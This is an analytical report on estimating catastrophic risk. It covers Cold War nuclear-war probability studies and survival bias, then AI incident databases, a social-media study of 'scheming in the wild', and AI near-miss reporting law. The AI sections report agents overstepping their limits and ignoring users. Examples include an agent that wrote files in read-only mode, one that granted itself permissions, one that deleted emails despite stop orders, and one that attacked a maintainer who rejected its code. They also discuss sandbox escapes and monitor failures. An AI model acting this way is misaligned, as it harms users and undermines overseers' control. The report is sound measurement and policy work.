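Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated how likely nuclear war had been during the Cold War. He combined historical incidents with assumptions about how easily each could have escalated, then updated the result to account for the fact that no war occurred.

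Lundgren gave equal weight to Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates, which gave him a starting estimate of 21.3% for the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. He assumed that war required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that such a provocation would have had a 50% chance of leading to nuclear war. He then lowered his estimate because no such provocation occurred. Counting all other Cold War crises together as one more Cuban crisis, he estimated a total risk of 14.3%.

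Lundgren estimated a 34.9% chance of nuclear war through a false alarm or accident during the Cold War. He weighted each mishap by how easily somebody could have mistaken it for an attack. Compared with an ordinary mishap in a crisis, a false missile warning counted five times as much and a mishap in calm times counted half as much. The total was 100 units. He counted one case in which somebody did mistake a mishap for an attack, and put the chance of such a mistake at 1.4% per unit. He then applied his own estimates of the chance that a mistake would lead to war, which were mostly between 10% and 80%.

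The one counted mistake was the Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983, when the system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren classified this as a mistake by the Soviet command system because its procedures called for Petrov to report an attack, but he acknowledged that one could also say Petrov simply did his job. More than half of the mishap estimate depends on this ambiguous incident, without which it would fall from 34.9% to 14.6%.

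Europe's great powers fought nine general wars between 1495 and 1945. Lundgren assumed that without nuclear weapons such wars would start at a rate of 2.5% a year, and that 65% of them would now become nuclear. He inferred how strongly nuclear weapons deter general wars from the 66 years without one. He put the probability of nuclear war through this conventional-war pathway at 19.2%.

Based on the crises and mishaps that actually occurred, Lundgren estimated a combined 44.3% risk of nuclear war over the 44 years of the Cold War. When he also allowed for conventional war, and for the possibility of more or fewer incidents, his estimate rose to 60.9%. Halving or doubling his main assumptions, all in the same direction, gave a range of 7.3% to 91.2% for the first estimate and 16.4% to 94.7% for the second.

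The table puts the estimates on a yearly basis, converting Lundgren's ranges at a constant rate.

| Estimate | Event | Central estimate per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | none | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | launch after a false alarm | 2% (mean), 0.9% (median) | 0.02–7% |
| Lundgren, crises and mishaps | nuclear war, as the Cold War unfolded | 1.3% | 0.2–5% |
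| Lundgren, all three pathways | nuclear war, with conventional war included | 2.1% | 0.4–6% |
| Hellman, 2020 | full-scale war from any cause | 1% | 0.3–3% |

Several central estimates are close to 1% a year, but their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. The studies used much of the same history, especially the Cuban missile crisis, and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate partly from Hellman. The studies also estimated different risks. If false alarms alone had a 1% chance of causing a launch each year, the chance of a launch from all causes would have to be higher.

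The ranges are wide mainly because every estimate includes a guess about at least one decision that nobody has made, and because the analysts multiplied several such guesses together. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that related evidence can help. Before the Concorde airliner crashed in 2000, its tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. No Concorde had crashed this way before, but engineers could have used leaks on other aircraft to estimate the chance of a fire. For nuclear war, Hellman suggests looking at failures of non-nuclear deterrence, such as the start of the First World War, and at war games that escalated.

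The comparison is useful, but it makes the nuclear evidence look stronger than it is. Burning fuel behaves similarly on different aircraft, and engineers can test it. A leader who faces nuclear retaliation may decide very differently from the Tsar in 1914.

### How close the incidents came

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war and identified 14 related scenarios, including intentional first strikes, escalation from conventional wars, false alarms and nuclear terrorism. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war. They declined to calculate a probability because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree on this.

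Lewis and colleagues (2014) argued that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while Tertrais (2017) argued that none since the Second World War had. They disagree about the probability of war given each incident, so a longer list of incidents would not settle the dispute.

Accounts differ widely on how close the Soviet submarine B-59 came to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships dropped depth charges to force it to the surface without knowing that it carried the torpedo. In some accounts, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo for launch, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit it. In others, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine was never close to firing.

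If the more alarming account is true, Hellman suggests about 25% as a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would have been used, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. If the other account is true, the chance could be close to zero. Giving the two accounts equal weight puts the estimate at around 12%. This is the chance of firing one torpedo, and a full-scale war would have required further escalation.

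The peaceful outcome of the Cuban crisis doesn't resolve the disagreement between Kennedy and Bundy either, because peace was the more likely result on both views. Someone who gave their estimates equal weight beforehand should now favour Bundy's, but only by about 63% to 37%. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls their assessments arguably the most compelling, because they had managed the crisis themselves, but thinks one can argue for either number, depending on how one interprets B-59 and the other close calls. Kennedy gave his estimate soon after the crisis and Bundy gave his 26 years later, but neither knew how close the submarine had reportedly come to firing.

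Andrew Bennett, writing on case studies of nuclear risk, expects lists of close calls to remain biased and incomplete because governments keep many of the records classified. He thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk, but that case studies cannot give precise estimates.

Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, has shown how much these uncertainties matter when an analyst estimates nuclear risk with a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents, a method borrowed from workplace safety. He assumes 63 years of cold war in a century. With one near miss a year and a one in 100 chance that each becomes a war, the result is 1 × 1/100 × 63, or 63%. With one near miss every ten years and a chance of one in 3,000, it is 0.1 × 1/3,000 × 63, or 0.21%. (Strictly, 0.63 is an expected number of wars, which means about a 47% chance of at least one.)

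The two results differ by a factor of 300. A factor of ten comes from how many events count as near misses, and the other 30 from how dangerous each one was. The list by Baum and colleagues has about 0.8 incidents a year, close to Turchin's higher rate, but it includes incidents that *might* have threatened war. A stricter definition would give fewer near misses with a higher average danger, so an analyst cannot reasonably choose the two numbers independently.

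The absence of war rules out only the highest estimates of how often an incident leads to war. If each of 60 incidents had had a one in ten chance of becoming a war, the chance that all would end peacefully would be about 0.2%. At one in 100 it would be 55%, and at one in 3,000 it would be 98%.

### Surveys and the Doomsday Clock

Because the historical record leaves so much uncertain, some people have surveyed experts. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which experts estimated the probability of a nuclear explosion in an attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and only 18 fell in the most common range, 1% to 9%.

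Scouras criticises the survey for not following established practice in questioning experts. It did not record their reasons, assumptions or uncertainty, and few people are expert in every factor involved in such a broad question. Barrett and colleagues used the answers in their estimate of nuclear terrorism and suspected that the survey's format had made the answers too high. Any such bias hardly affected their total, because ordinary false alarms contributed far more.

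Scouras is also sceptical of the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to express how close the world is to disaster. The *Bulletin* has never defined the scale, so nobody can say whether five minutes to midnight means twice the risk of ten. It may also set the clock partly to promote certain policies. The *Bulletin* moves the hands only every few years, so the clock did not reflect the Cuban crisis, which happened while the clock showed declining risk.

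Scouras is only slightly less critical of the numerical estimates. Most are intuitive, he writes, and the rest use simple, perhaps simplistic, analysis. People who estimate by intuition tend to say either 1% or 50%, which suggests that intuition cannot make finer distinctions. Analysts who calculate the risk do not reliably agree. For nuclear terrorism, one calculation gave 29% in a decade and another gave less than one in a million per attempt. He thinks the advantage of calculation is that readers can see where the numbers came from.

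Hellman's own estimates show how much judgement can change an estimate of risk. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the risk before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years. During the war, he thought the risk was equal to playing once a year, or about 17% annually. He did not base this fifteenfold increase on a new count of escalations.

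### Survival bias

All of these studies treat the absence of a nuclear war as evidence. But a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to observe it, so people might see a past without nuclear war even if the risk had been high.

Let W be the probability of a war during some period, and q the probability that observers remain after one. Of all the possible histories that still contain observers, the share with no war is:

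**(1 − W) ÷ (1 − W + Wq)**

If everyone survives a war, q is 1 and the share is 1 − W, as in an ordinary calculation. If nobody survives, q is 0 and the share is 1, whatever the value of W. Anyone alive would then see a clean record, so the record could not help them tell whether the risk was high or low.

The table compares a 50% risk of war with a 1% risk. The last column is the factor by which a record without war favours the lower risk.

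| Chance that observers remain after a war (q) | Clean record if W is 50% | Clean record if W is 1% | Factor in favour of low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 99.8% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied this reasoning to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that observers cannot see because it would have prevented their existence. In the paper's simple model, a disaster has probability P, and humanity's ancestors survive it with probability Q. The share of surviving histories that contain the disaster is PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is about 9%. Someone who took 9% as the disaster's probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

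Thomas (2024) disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that the hidden histories do not bias estimates in the way survivorship bias does. One reason to doubt the bias is that it disappears when the calculation includes the probability that observers exist at all. That probability is 1 − W + Wq, which is lower when the risk is high. Multiplying it by the share of clean records in the formula above gives exactly 1 − W, the ordinary result. On this view, survival is evidence that the risk was low, and the shadow appears only if analysts ignore that evidence.

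The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story supports the objection. A prisoner faces fifty marksmen, who all fire and miss. He could not have observed his own death, but it would be strange for him to conclude that his survival is no evidence about whether they meant to kill him.

The disagreement is partly about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers who actually exist. If there are many similar planets, this leads to the formula with q, and therefore to the shadow. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist, which cancels the shadow. Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right, and the question cannot be answered by counting incidents.

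For nuclear war, the dispute matters less than for an extinction event. Scouras argues that there is no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth. If the question is whether any observers remain, q is therefore close to 1. But if analysts weight histories by the number of people in them, q can be much lower. Lundgren considered a war followed by a nuclear winter that kills 80% of the world's population, which corresponds to a q of 0.2. Hellman noted that even his own rejection of a 10% annual risk might need another look if McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was right that the world had been lucky to avoid nuclear war.

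Near misses leave people alive to record them, but the bias still lowers the number of alarms that survivors find in their records. Suppose that serious alarms occur m times a year on average, and each has an independent chance c of causing a war that leaves no observers. Over T years, the expected number of alarms is mT. People are less likely to survive a period with more alarms, so the expected number in survivors' records is only mT(1 − c). On average, the records undercount alarms by 1% if c is one in 100, and by half if c is one in two.

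Near-miss counts therefore give a nearly correct rate of alarms when c, the chance that an alarm ends in war, is low. But estimates of c from these counts are still biased, because the survivors' record contains only alarms that ended without a war, whatever c was. A long list of peaceful endings suggests that c is low if survival counts as evidence, and otherwise gives no information about c.

Records of how each alarm ended can narrow the problem. Suppose an alarm causes a war only if operators, then senior officers, then a national leader all fail to stop it. Survivors can count how often operators and officers failed, because the leader could still prevent the war, but they will never find an alarm that the leader failed to stop.

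## Counts of AI incidents and the missing denominator

AI researchers have thousands of incidents to study, while researchers on nuclear war have a few dozen. But most AI systems, unlike reactors, have no public figures on how much they are used, so we can learn little about how often they fail from the number of incidents in a database.

### What one entry means

The AI Incident Database groups public reports about the same event under one incident number. Its editors added 148 numbers between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). By late September, the numbers had reached at least 1697. Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.

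The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses language models to reclassify the same database's reports under five taxonomies (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Adding the tracker's totals to the database's would count the same events twice.

The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 18,700 incidents and hazards in 2026. Software builds it from news articles and groups those that cover the same event. The number of events behind each entry varies widely. The monitor lists an article about possible future job losses as a hazard, although nothing had happened yet. Another entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, is based on a news story about more than 300 separate incidents but counts them as one. AI generated that entry's summary and classification.

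In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a smaller collection of records about AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation. A record can describe a single event, an attack campaign or a vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited.

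| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but this is not the chance that an agent failure causes harm. If researchers had published 200 more harmless demonstrations, the share would have fallen to 27% without any change in the agents. Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants. This difference does not show that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm,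 while more than half of the autonomous records are actual attacks and failures.

The registry is also a poor source of data on controls, such as approval steps. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't indicate whether a control held or failed. The other 97 can't show how often controls hold, because people seldom report the ones that worked.

### Entries that bear on catastrophe

Apparently no one has published a count of how many entries in these collections describe events that could lead to catastrophe. In the nuclear program's first study, fewer than 1% of the reports passed this kind of screening. The share for AI could also be small, because many reports concern harms that are serious for the victims but unlikely to grow into a disaster. Since 2023, according to TIME, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving vehicles, facial recognition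 and content moderation combined.

By a rough count, the agent registry has 38 records in which a generative system acted harmfully, or nearly did, without an attacker. These are the records closest to a loss-of-control pathway, and 34 of them involved real harm. Some of the attacks in the registry could be early steps toward a major cyberattack.

These records would be difficult to place on an event tree because Kumar and colleagues have no usable data on how much authority the agents had, whether the damage was reversible or how much money it cost. An analyst needs these facts to judge how many barriers remained between a deleted database and $1 billion in losses.

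### "Scheming in the wild"

Incident databases depend heavily on the press, which has little reason to report that a coding agent ignored an instruction. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched social media for such cases instead. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

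They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that an AI system's developers or users do not want. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be covert or misaligned, so an agent that openly disobeys its user can count.

The researchers collected posts from X, formerly Twitter, between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence. The researchers kept posts scoring at least 5 and merged reports of the same event.

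| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but at that stage they were only possible reports of misbehaviour. The final count of 698 incidents depends strongly on the researchers' choice of 5 as the minimum score. Of those incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, meaning that scheming-related explanations seemed more likely than ordinary ones, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the report's credibility in some doubt. A minimum score of 6 would have left 182 incidents. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9.

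To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is good evidence that the model applies the scale much as an expert would. It is weaker evidence that the count of 895 credible reports is accurate, because such reports were so rare among the posts the model scored. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to, say, 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 would be false, yet a sample of 52 posts would contain only 0.1 such errors on average.

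The highest-scoring incident involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In a third, a Gemini agent gave itself permission to change files it was only allowed to read. Most of the harm was limited or reversible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incident, and they acknowledged that poor understanding of instructions might explain the more damaging cases better than scheming.

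The monthly count of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the researchers could not separate a change in the models' behaviour from wider use of agents or from users posting better evidence.

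The centre now continues the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, reported that the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and had identified 1,664 by 9 August. The near-doubling in July was a recovery from an earlier fall. The daily average had dropped from a peak of 10.5 incidents in March to about 5.3 in June, and in the 30 days to 7 August it was 11.3, only 8% above the March peak.

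The later incidents also vary widely in importance. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed a gym member from the waiting list for a morning class so that its own user could have the place.

### Why 698 out of 183,420 is not a failure rate

People wrote the 183,420 posts because something seemed wrong, and a language model then selected them for the same reason. The posts are therefore not a sample of conversations, and the millions of sessions in which an agent did its job and the user posted nothing are missing. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but this doesn't show that AI systems scheme in about one of every 260 conversations.

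The percentage also depends on how posts were collected and filtered. If the first model had let through another 183,420 jokes and complaints, the result would have halved to 0.19%. It would have been 0.02% with all 3.4 million collected posts as the denominator. The units don't match either, since the numerator counts incidents after merging duplicates and the denominator counts posts.

What the researchers observed is the product of three quantities:

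**counted incidents = agent runs × failures per run × share of failures that enter the count**

Only the left-hand side is known. The share on the right is probably small, because a user has to notice the failure, recognise that it matters and post evidence on X. Most posters are software developers, and many developers cannot share their employers' work. Users are least likely to notice failures that the agent hides well, and these matter most for scheming.

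The same formula applies to the 4.9-fold rise. Suppose the share of failures entering the count rose 1.7-fold, in line with the number of screened posts. Failures per run then rose by 44% if agent runs doubled over the same period, but fell by 28% if runs quadrupled. Without usage figures, an analyst cannot tell whether the agents became more or less reliable.

### When incidents double and use triples

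Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. The number of incidents can rise while the incident rate falls, or the reverse.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Agent runs | 1 million | 3 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 100 | 67 |

Incidents doubled, but each run became a third less likely to end in one. The count alone would wrongly suggest that the systems had become less safe. The rate alone can also mislead, because if the later steps of a pathway are no less likely than before, the expected number of catastrophes per year has doubled too.

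The rate matters for forecasting. If runs triple again to 9 million, applying the Year 2 rate gives a forecast of 600 incidents in Year 3, while assuming that the count will double again gives 400. Both forecasts are reliable only if the share of incidents reported stays the same. If only half of all incidents were recorded in Year 1 and all of them were in Year 2, the true number was 200 in both years and the rate fell by two-thirds.

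Self-driving cars are the main exception, as Santoro explains. Regulators can compare crashes per mile across companies, places and years, because American rules require companies to report crashes and the vehicles' data show how far they travelled. Miles are an imperfect measure of exposure, since a mile in heavy rain is not equivalent to a mile on an empty road. Crashes are also much harder to overlook than an AI agent's false claim that it has saved a file.

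Even with full access to usage data, researchers would have to choose a unit for the denominator. Santoro notes that in health care it could be the number of model outputs, decisions in which a clinician uses a model, or patient encounters in which AI plays any role. Each would give a different rate for the same harms. For agents, the choice matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an old agent fails once in 1,000 one-hour runs, while its successor fails five times in 1,000 ten-hour runs. The new agent fails five times as often per run but half as often per hour.

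Dividing incident counts by a convenient denominator can be more misleading than using none. The OECD monitor shows that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could have fallen because AI became safer or because journalists wrote more about investments and product launches.

### Pooling across model generations

When events were few, the nuclear program could combine data from several years with some justification, because the same reactors ran for decades. AI systems change much faster. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine models and one agent framework, OpenClaw, that developers released between November 2025 and March 2026. None was available when their count began in October, so the 65 incidents in the first month and the 319 in the last came from different mixes of systems.

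Suppose an old model fails 90 times in 900,000 runs and its replacement fails 50 times in its first 100,000. The pooled record shows 140 failures in a million runs. If everybody then switches to the new model and makes another million runs, the pooled rate implies 140 failures, but the new model's own rate implies 500. The pooled estimate also looks misleadingly precise. With 140 events, its 95% margin of error is only about 17% either way, but that margin assumes a constant rate and ignores any change in the system.

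The error can be in the opposite direction if the new model is safer. It can also affect estimates of the later steps of a pathway. Most of the agents in the study worked with code and data, where users could often undo the damage from backups. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the same tendencies would do much more harm in agents with access to critical infrastructure. The share of past failures that ended harmlessly is therefore a poor estimate of the share that would do so with more powerful agents.

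Analyzing each generation separately avoids this bias but leaves less data on each. By the time a model has a long record, most of its users may have moved to another.

### What a count can establish

These records are most useful for showing that something happens at all, which takes only one authentic case. The posts from X contain apparent examples of models breaking rules and deceiving people in ordinary use, including a coding agent that recognised it was in read-only mode and wrote a file anyway. Before the study, sceptics could argue that models did such things mainly because researchers had designed experiments to encourage it. The researchers found no case of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, but they would not expect to find one outside testing.

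Incident records also show which kinds of failure are missing from tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, all of which involve an attacker planting an instruction in text that the agent reads. An agent could pass every case and still delete a database unprompted, and the registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, so it benefits if customers worry about gaps in testing, but anyone can check the comparison against the published test cases.

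Trends need more caution. NASA warns that voluntary reports to its aviation safety system cannot show a stable trend, and AI use is changing much faster than air travel. A large rise under a fixed search and scoring method is still a reason to investigate, especially when it outpaces general discussion, as the rise to March 2026 did. The 8% difference between March and early August is too small to interpret.

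If most of the 698 reports are authentic, at least several hundred such events occurred in five months, and the true number was almost certainly higher. An analyst could use that figure as a minimum for a very broad initiating event, such as "an agent acts against its user's wishes". But it can't be used to calculate a particular model's failure rate, compare companies fairly, or estimate how likely a monitor or human reviewer is to stop an agent that has begun to misbehave. Those estimates require counting the uneventful runs too, and the logs that could show them belong mostly to AI developers and their customers.

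## Who reports AI near misses, and why many go unreported

Outsiders learn of an AI near miss only if somebody notices it and somebody then reports it. The developers and customers who hold the logs are best placed to do both, but they often have reasons to keep quiet. The share of events that enter a record is therefore a product of two probabilities:

**reported events = true events × P(detected) × P(reported, given detection)**

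Detection here means recognising the event as a near miss. An engineer who sees a strange line in a log and dismisses it has not detected anything. With invented numbers, reports can double from 10 to 20 in several ways:

| | True events | Detected | Reported, given detection | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 | 40% | 25% | 10 |
| Twice as many events | 200 | 40% | 25% | 20 |
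| Better monitoring | 100 | 80% | 25% | 20 |
| Greater willingness to report | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Fewer events, better monitoring and reporting | 50 | 80% | 50% | 20 |

In the last row, the developers have halved the number of near misses, but the number of public reports has doubled. A regulator that judged companies by their number of reports would penalise the behaviour it wanted to encourage.

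Whether an event is reported also depends on whether it causes harm. Suppose 1,000 escapes from sandboxes cause no harm and 10 do, and outsiders hear of 2% of the harmless escapes and 90% of the harmful ones. The record then contains 20 harmless escapes and 9 harmful ones. An analyst relying on this record would conclude that 31% of escapes cause harm, when the true figure is about 1%.

The analyst would also count 29 escapes, when there were 1,010. The two errors nearly cancel when multiplied, since 31% of 29 gives 9 harmful escapes and the true number is 10. But they don't cancel for a catastrophe, because the probability of a step that has never occurred can't be estimated from the record alone. If the analyst takes that probability from expert judgement and multiplies it by the 29 recorded escapes, the estimated frequency of catastrophe will be about 35 times too low, even if the experts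 are right.

### Reasons to report and reasons to keep quiet

AI developers hold most of the evidence of near misses and also risk the most by reporting them. A report may lead to a lawsuit or an investigation, or reveal to competitors how a system works. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and health care, for lessons that might apply to AI. They found that people and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Firms that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer written records, which can make an event impossible to reconstruct.

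Companies can also exploit unclear rules. When American road-safety regulators did not make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the same problem regulators had identified. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

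Publicity can also benefit a developer. A candid account may win the trust of regulators and customers, and an alarming one advertises the model's capabilities. A developer that wants stricter regulation may want its incidents known. If a victim or journalist is about to publish, the developer has a reason to publish its own account first. These motives favour publishing dramatic incidents that ended well, so the near misses a developer chooses to publish are unlikely to be typical.

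Customers may see damage that the developer cannot, such as a missing file. But a customer who reports it also reveals to its own clients that their data was at risk. Some customers may not know whom to tell. Wei and Heim note that not all developers have a channel for reports of harm, and that existing report forms don't always record what happened.

Employees see failures that outsiders never learn about, but may fear losing their jobs if they report them. Outside evaluators have a professional interest in publishing the failures they find, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models and may accept limits on what they can publish. Journalists look for what is new, so they report the first agent to break out of a sandbox but may not report the fiftieth. A count based on press reports can therefore level off while the number of escapes keeps rising.

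### When a near miss looks like a success

People may also not report a near miss because they regard it as good news. In one experiment from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped checks on a possible design flaw because time was short. Some read that the mission succeeded without trouble, some that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived by luck, and some that the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and lower after the failure, although the manager had made the same decisions each time.

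In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and chose whether to drive through a dust storm that might break a wheel. Those who knew that rovers had come through earlier storms undamaged were more likely to drive on than those who did not, even though both groups had the same figure for the chance of a wheel failure.

A near miss justifies some reassurance when a barrier stopped it. If a monitor catches an agent leaving its sandbox, an analyst should count that as one success when estimating how often the monitor fails. But if the agent stops only because its computing budget has run out, no barrier has worked, and the harmless ending gives little reason to expect the next incident to end harmlessly.

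Engineers who treat both cases as successes may report neither. After several harmless escapes, they may start to see escapes as normal and stop filing reports, so the count falls even though nothing has become safer. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people become more cautious when an account stresses how close the event came to causing harm. Near misses that frightened somebody are therefore more likely to be reported, but they are not necessarily the ones most likely to have ended in catastrophe. Report forms could reduce this bias by including questions about which barriers were left and whether any had been tested.

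### Voluntary and mandatory systems

The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, involved the industry early in the design. It handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines. NASA removes details that would identify the person reporting and, with certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to enforce its rules, so pilots have little to fear from reporting their mistakes.

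Kris Shrishak, a technology policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, has proposed a similar voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for AI near misses. He argues that existing collections rely on media reports and so leave out prevented incidents that developers could learn from.

American railways copied the design, with NASA again in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily. The developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run one of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions. General-purpose AI also causes harm in many industries, so the people who know about an incident may have no connection with one another.

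Mandatory reporting systems depend less on goodwill. An estimated 90% of the reports in the main American database of problems with medical devices and drugs are ones that manufacturers were required to file. But most mandatory rules cover only serious harm, so they exclude most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm.

Nuclear power is an exception, because its operators must report failed safety functions whether or not anyone is hurt. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever an agent reaches a network outside its sandbox, or whenever a monitor stops working during a run. This would spare developers from having to judge how dangerous the event was.

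Someone would still have to choose the threshold for reporting. Phimister and colleagues warn that a high threshold misses important events, particularly ones nobody foresaw, while a low one can hide serious reports among false alarms and persuade people that the system is useless. They also say a precise definition may be impossible for a new technology. This applies to AI agents, because nobody has a complete list of the ways they can fail.

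In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public. They found that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Wei and Heim also think several systems may be necessary, because people can rarely use a single system both to learn from mistakes and to punish them.

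The best reporting system for preventing accidents may not be the best for estimating their probability. A voluntary system can gather thousands of useful reports without anyone knowing what share of near misses they represent. An analyst could estimate how often near misses happen from a system that captured only 20% of them, if that share was known and constant. A mandatory rule that clearly defines what must be reported comes closer to meeting those conditions, but only if inspectors check that companies obey it.

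### What the law requires in late 2026

Wei and Heim found that, by November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content, which has little to do with agents escaping control.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". A harmless near miss qualifies only if a model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that openly leaves its sandbox and reads files on another organisation's server may therefore fall outside the law. The condition is also circular, because the developer must judge whether catastrophic risk has increased before deciding whether to send the government evidence about that risk.

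A California law, as it appears in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. A near miss might appear in one of these summaries, but the law does not require developers to list near misses.

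The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so it excludes most harmless near misses too. Its reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. They give a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has.

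California's law protects whistleblowers and New York's does not, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's 2026 amendment cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each one after that. Both states class a developer as large at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. Such a penalty may cost a company less than the lawsuits or lost customers that could follow a report.

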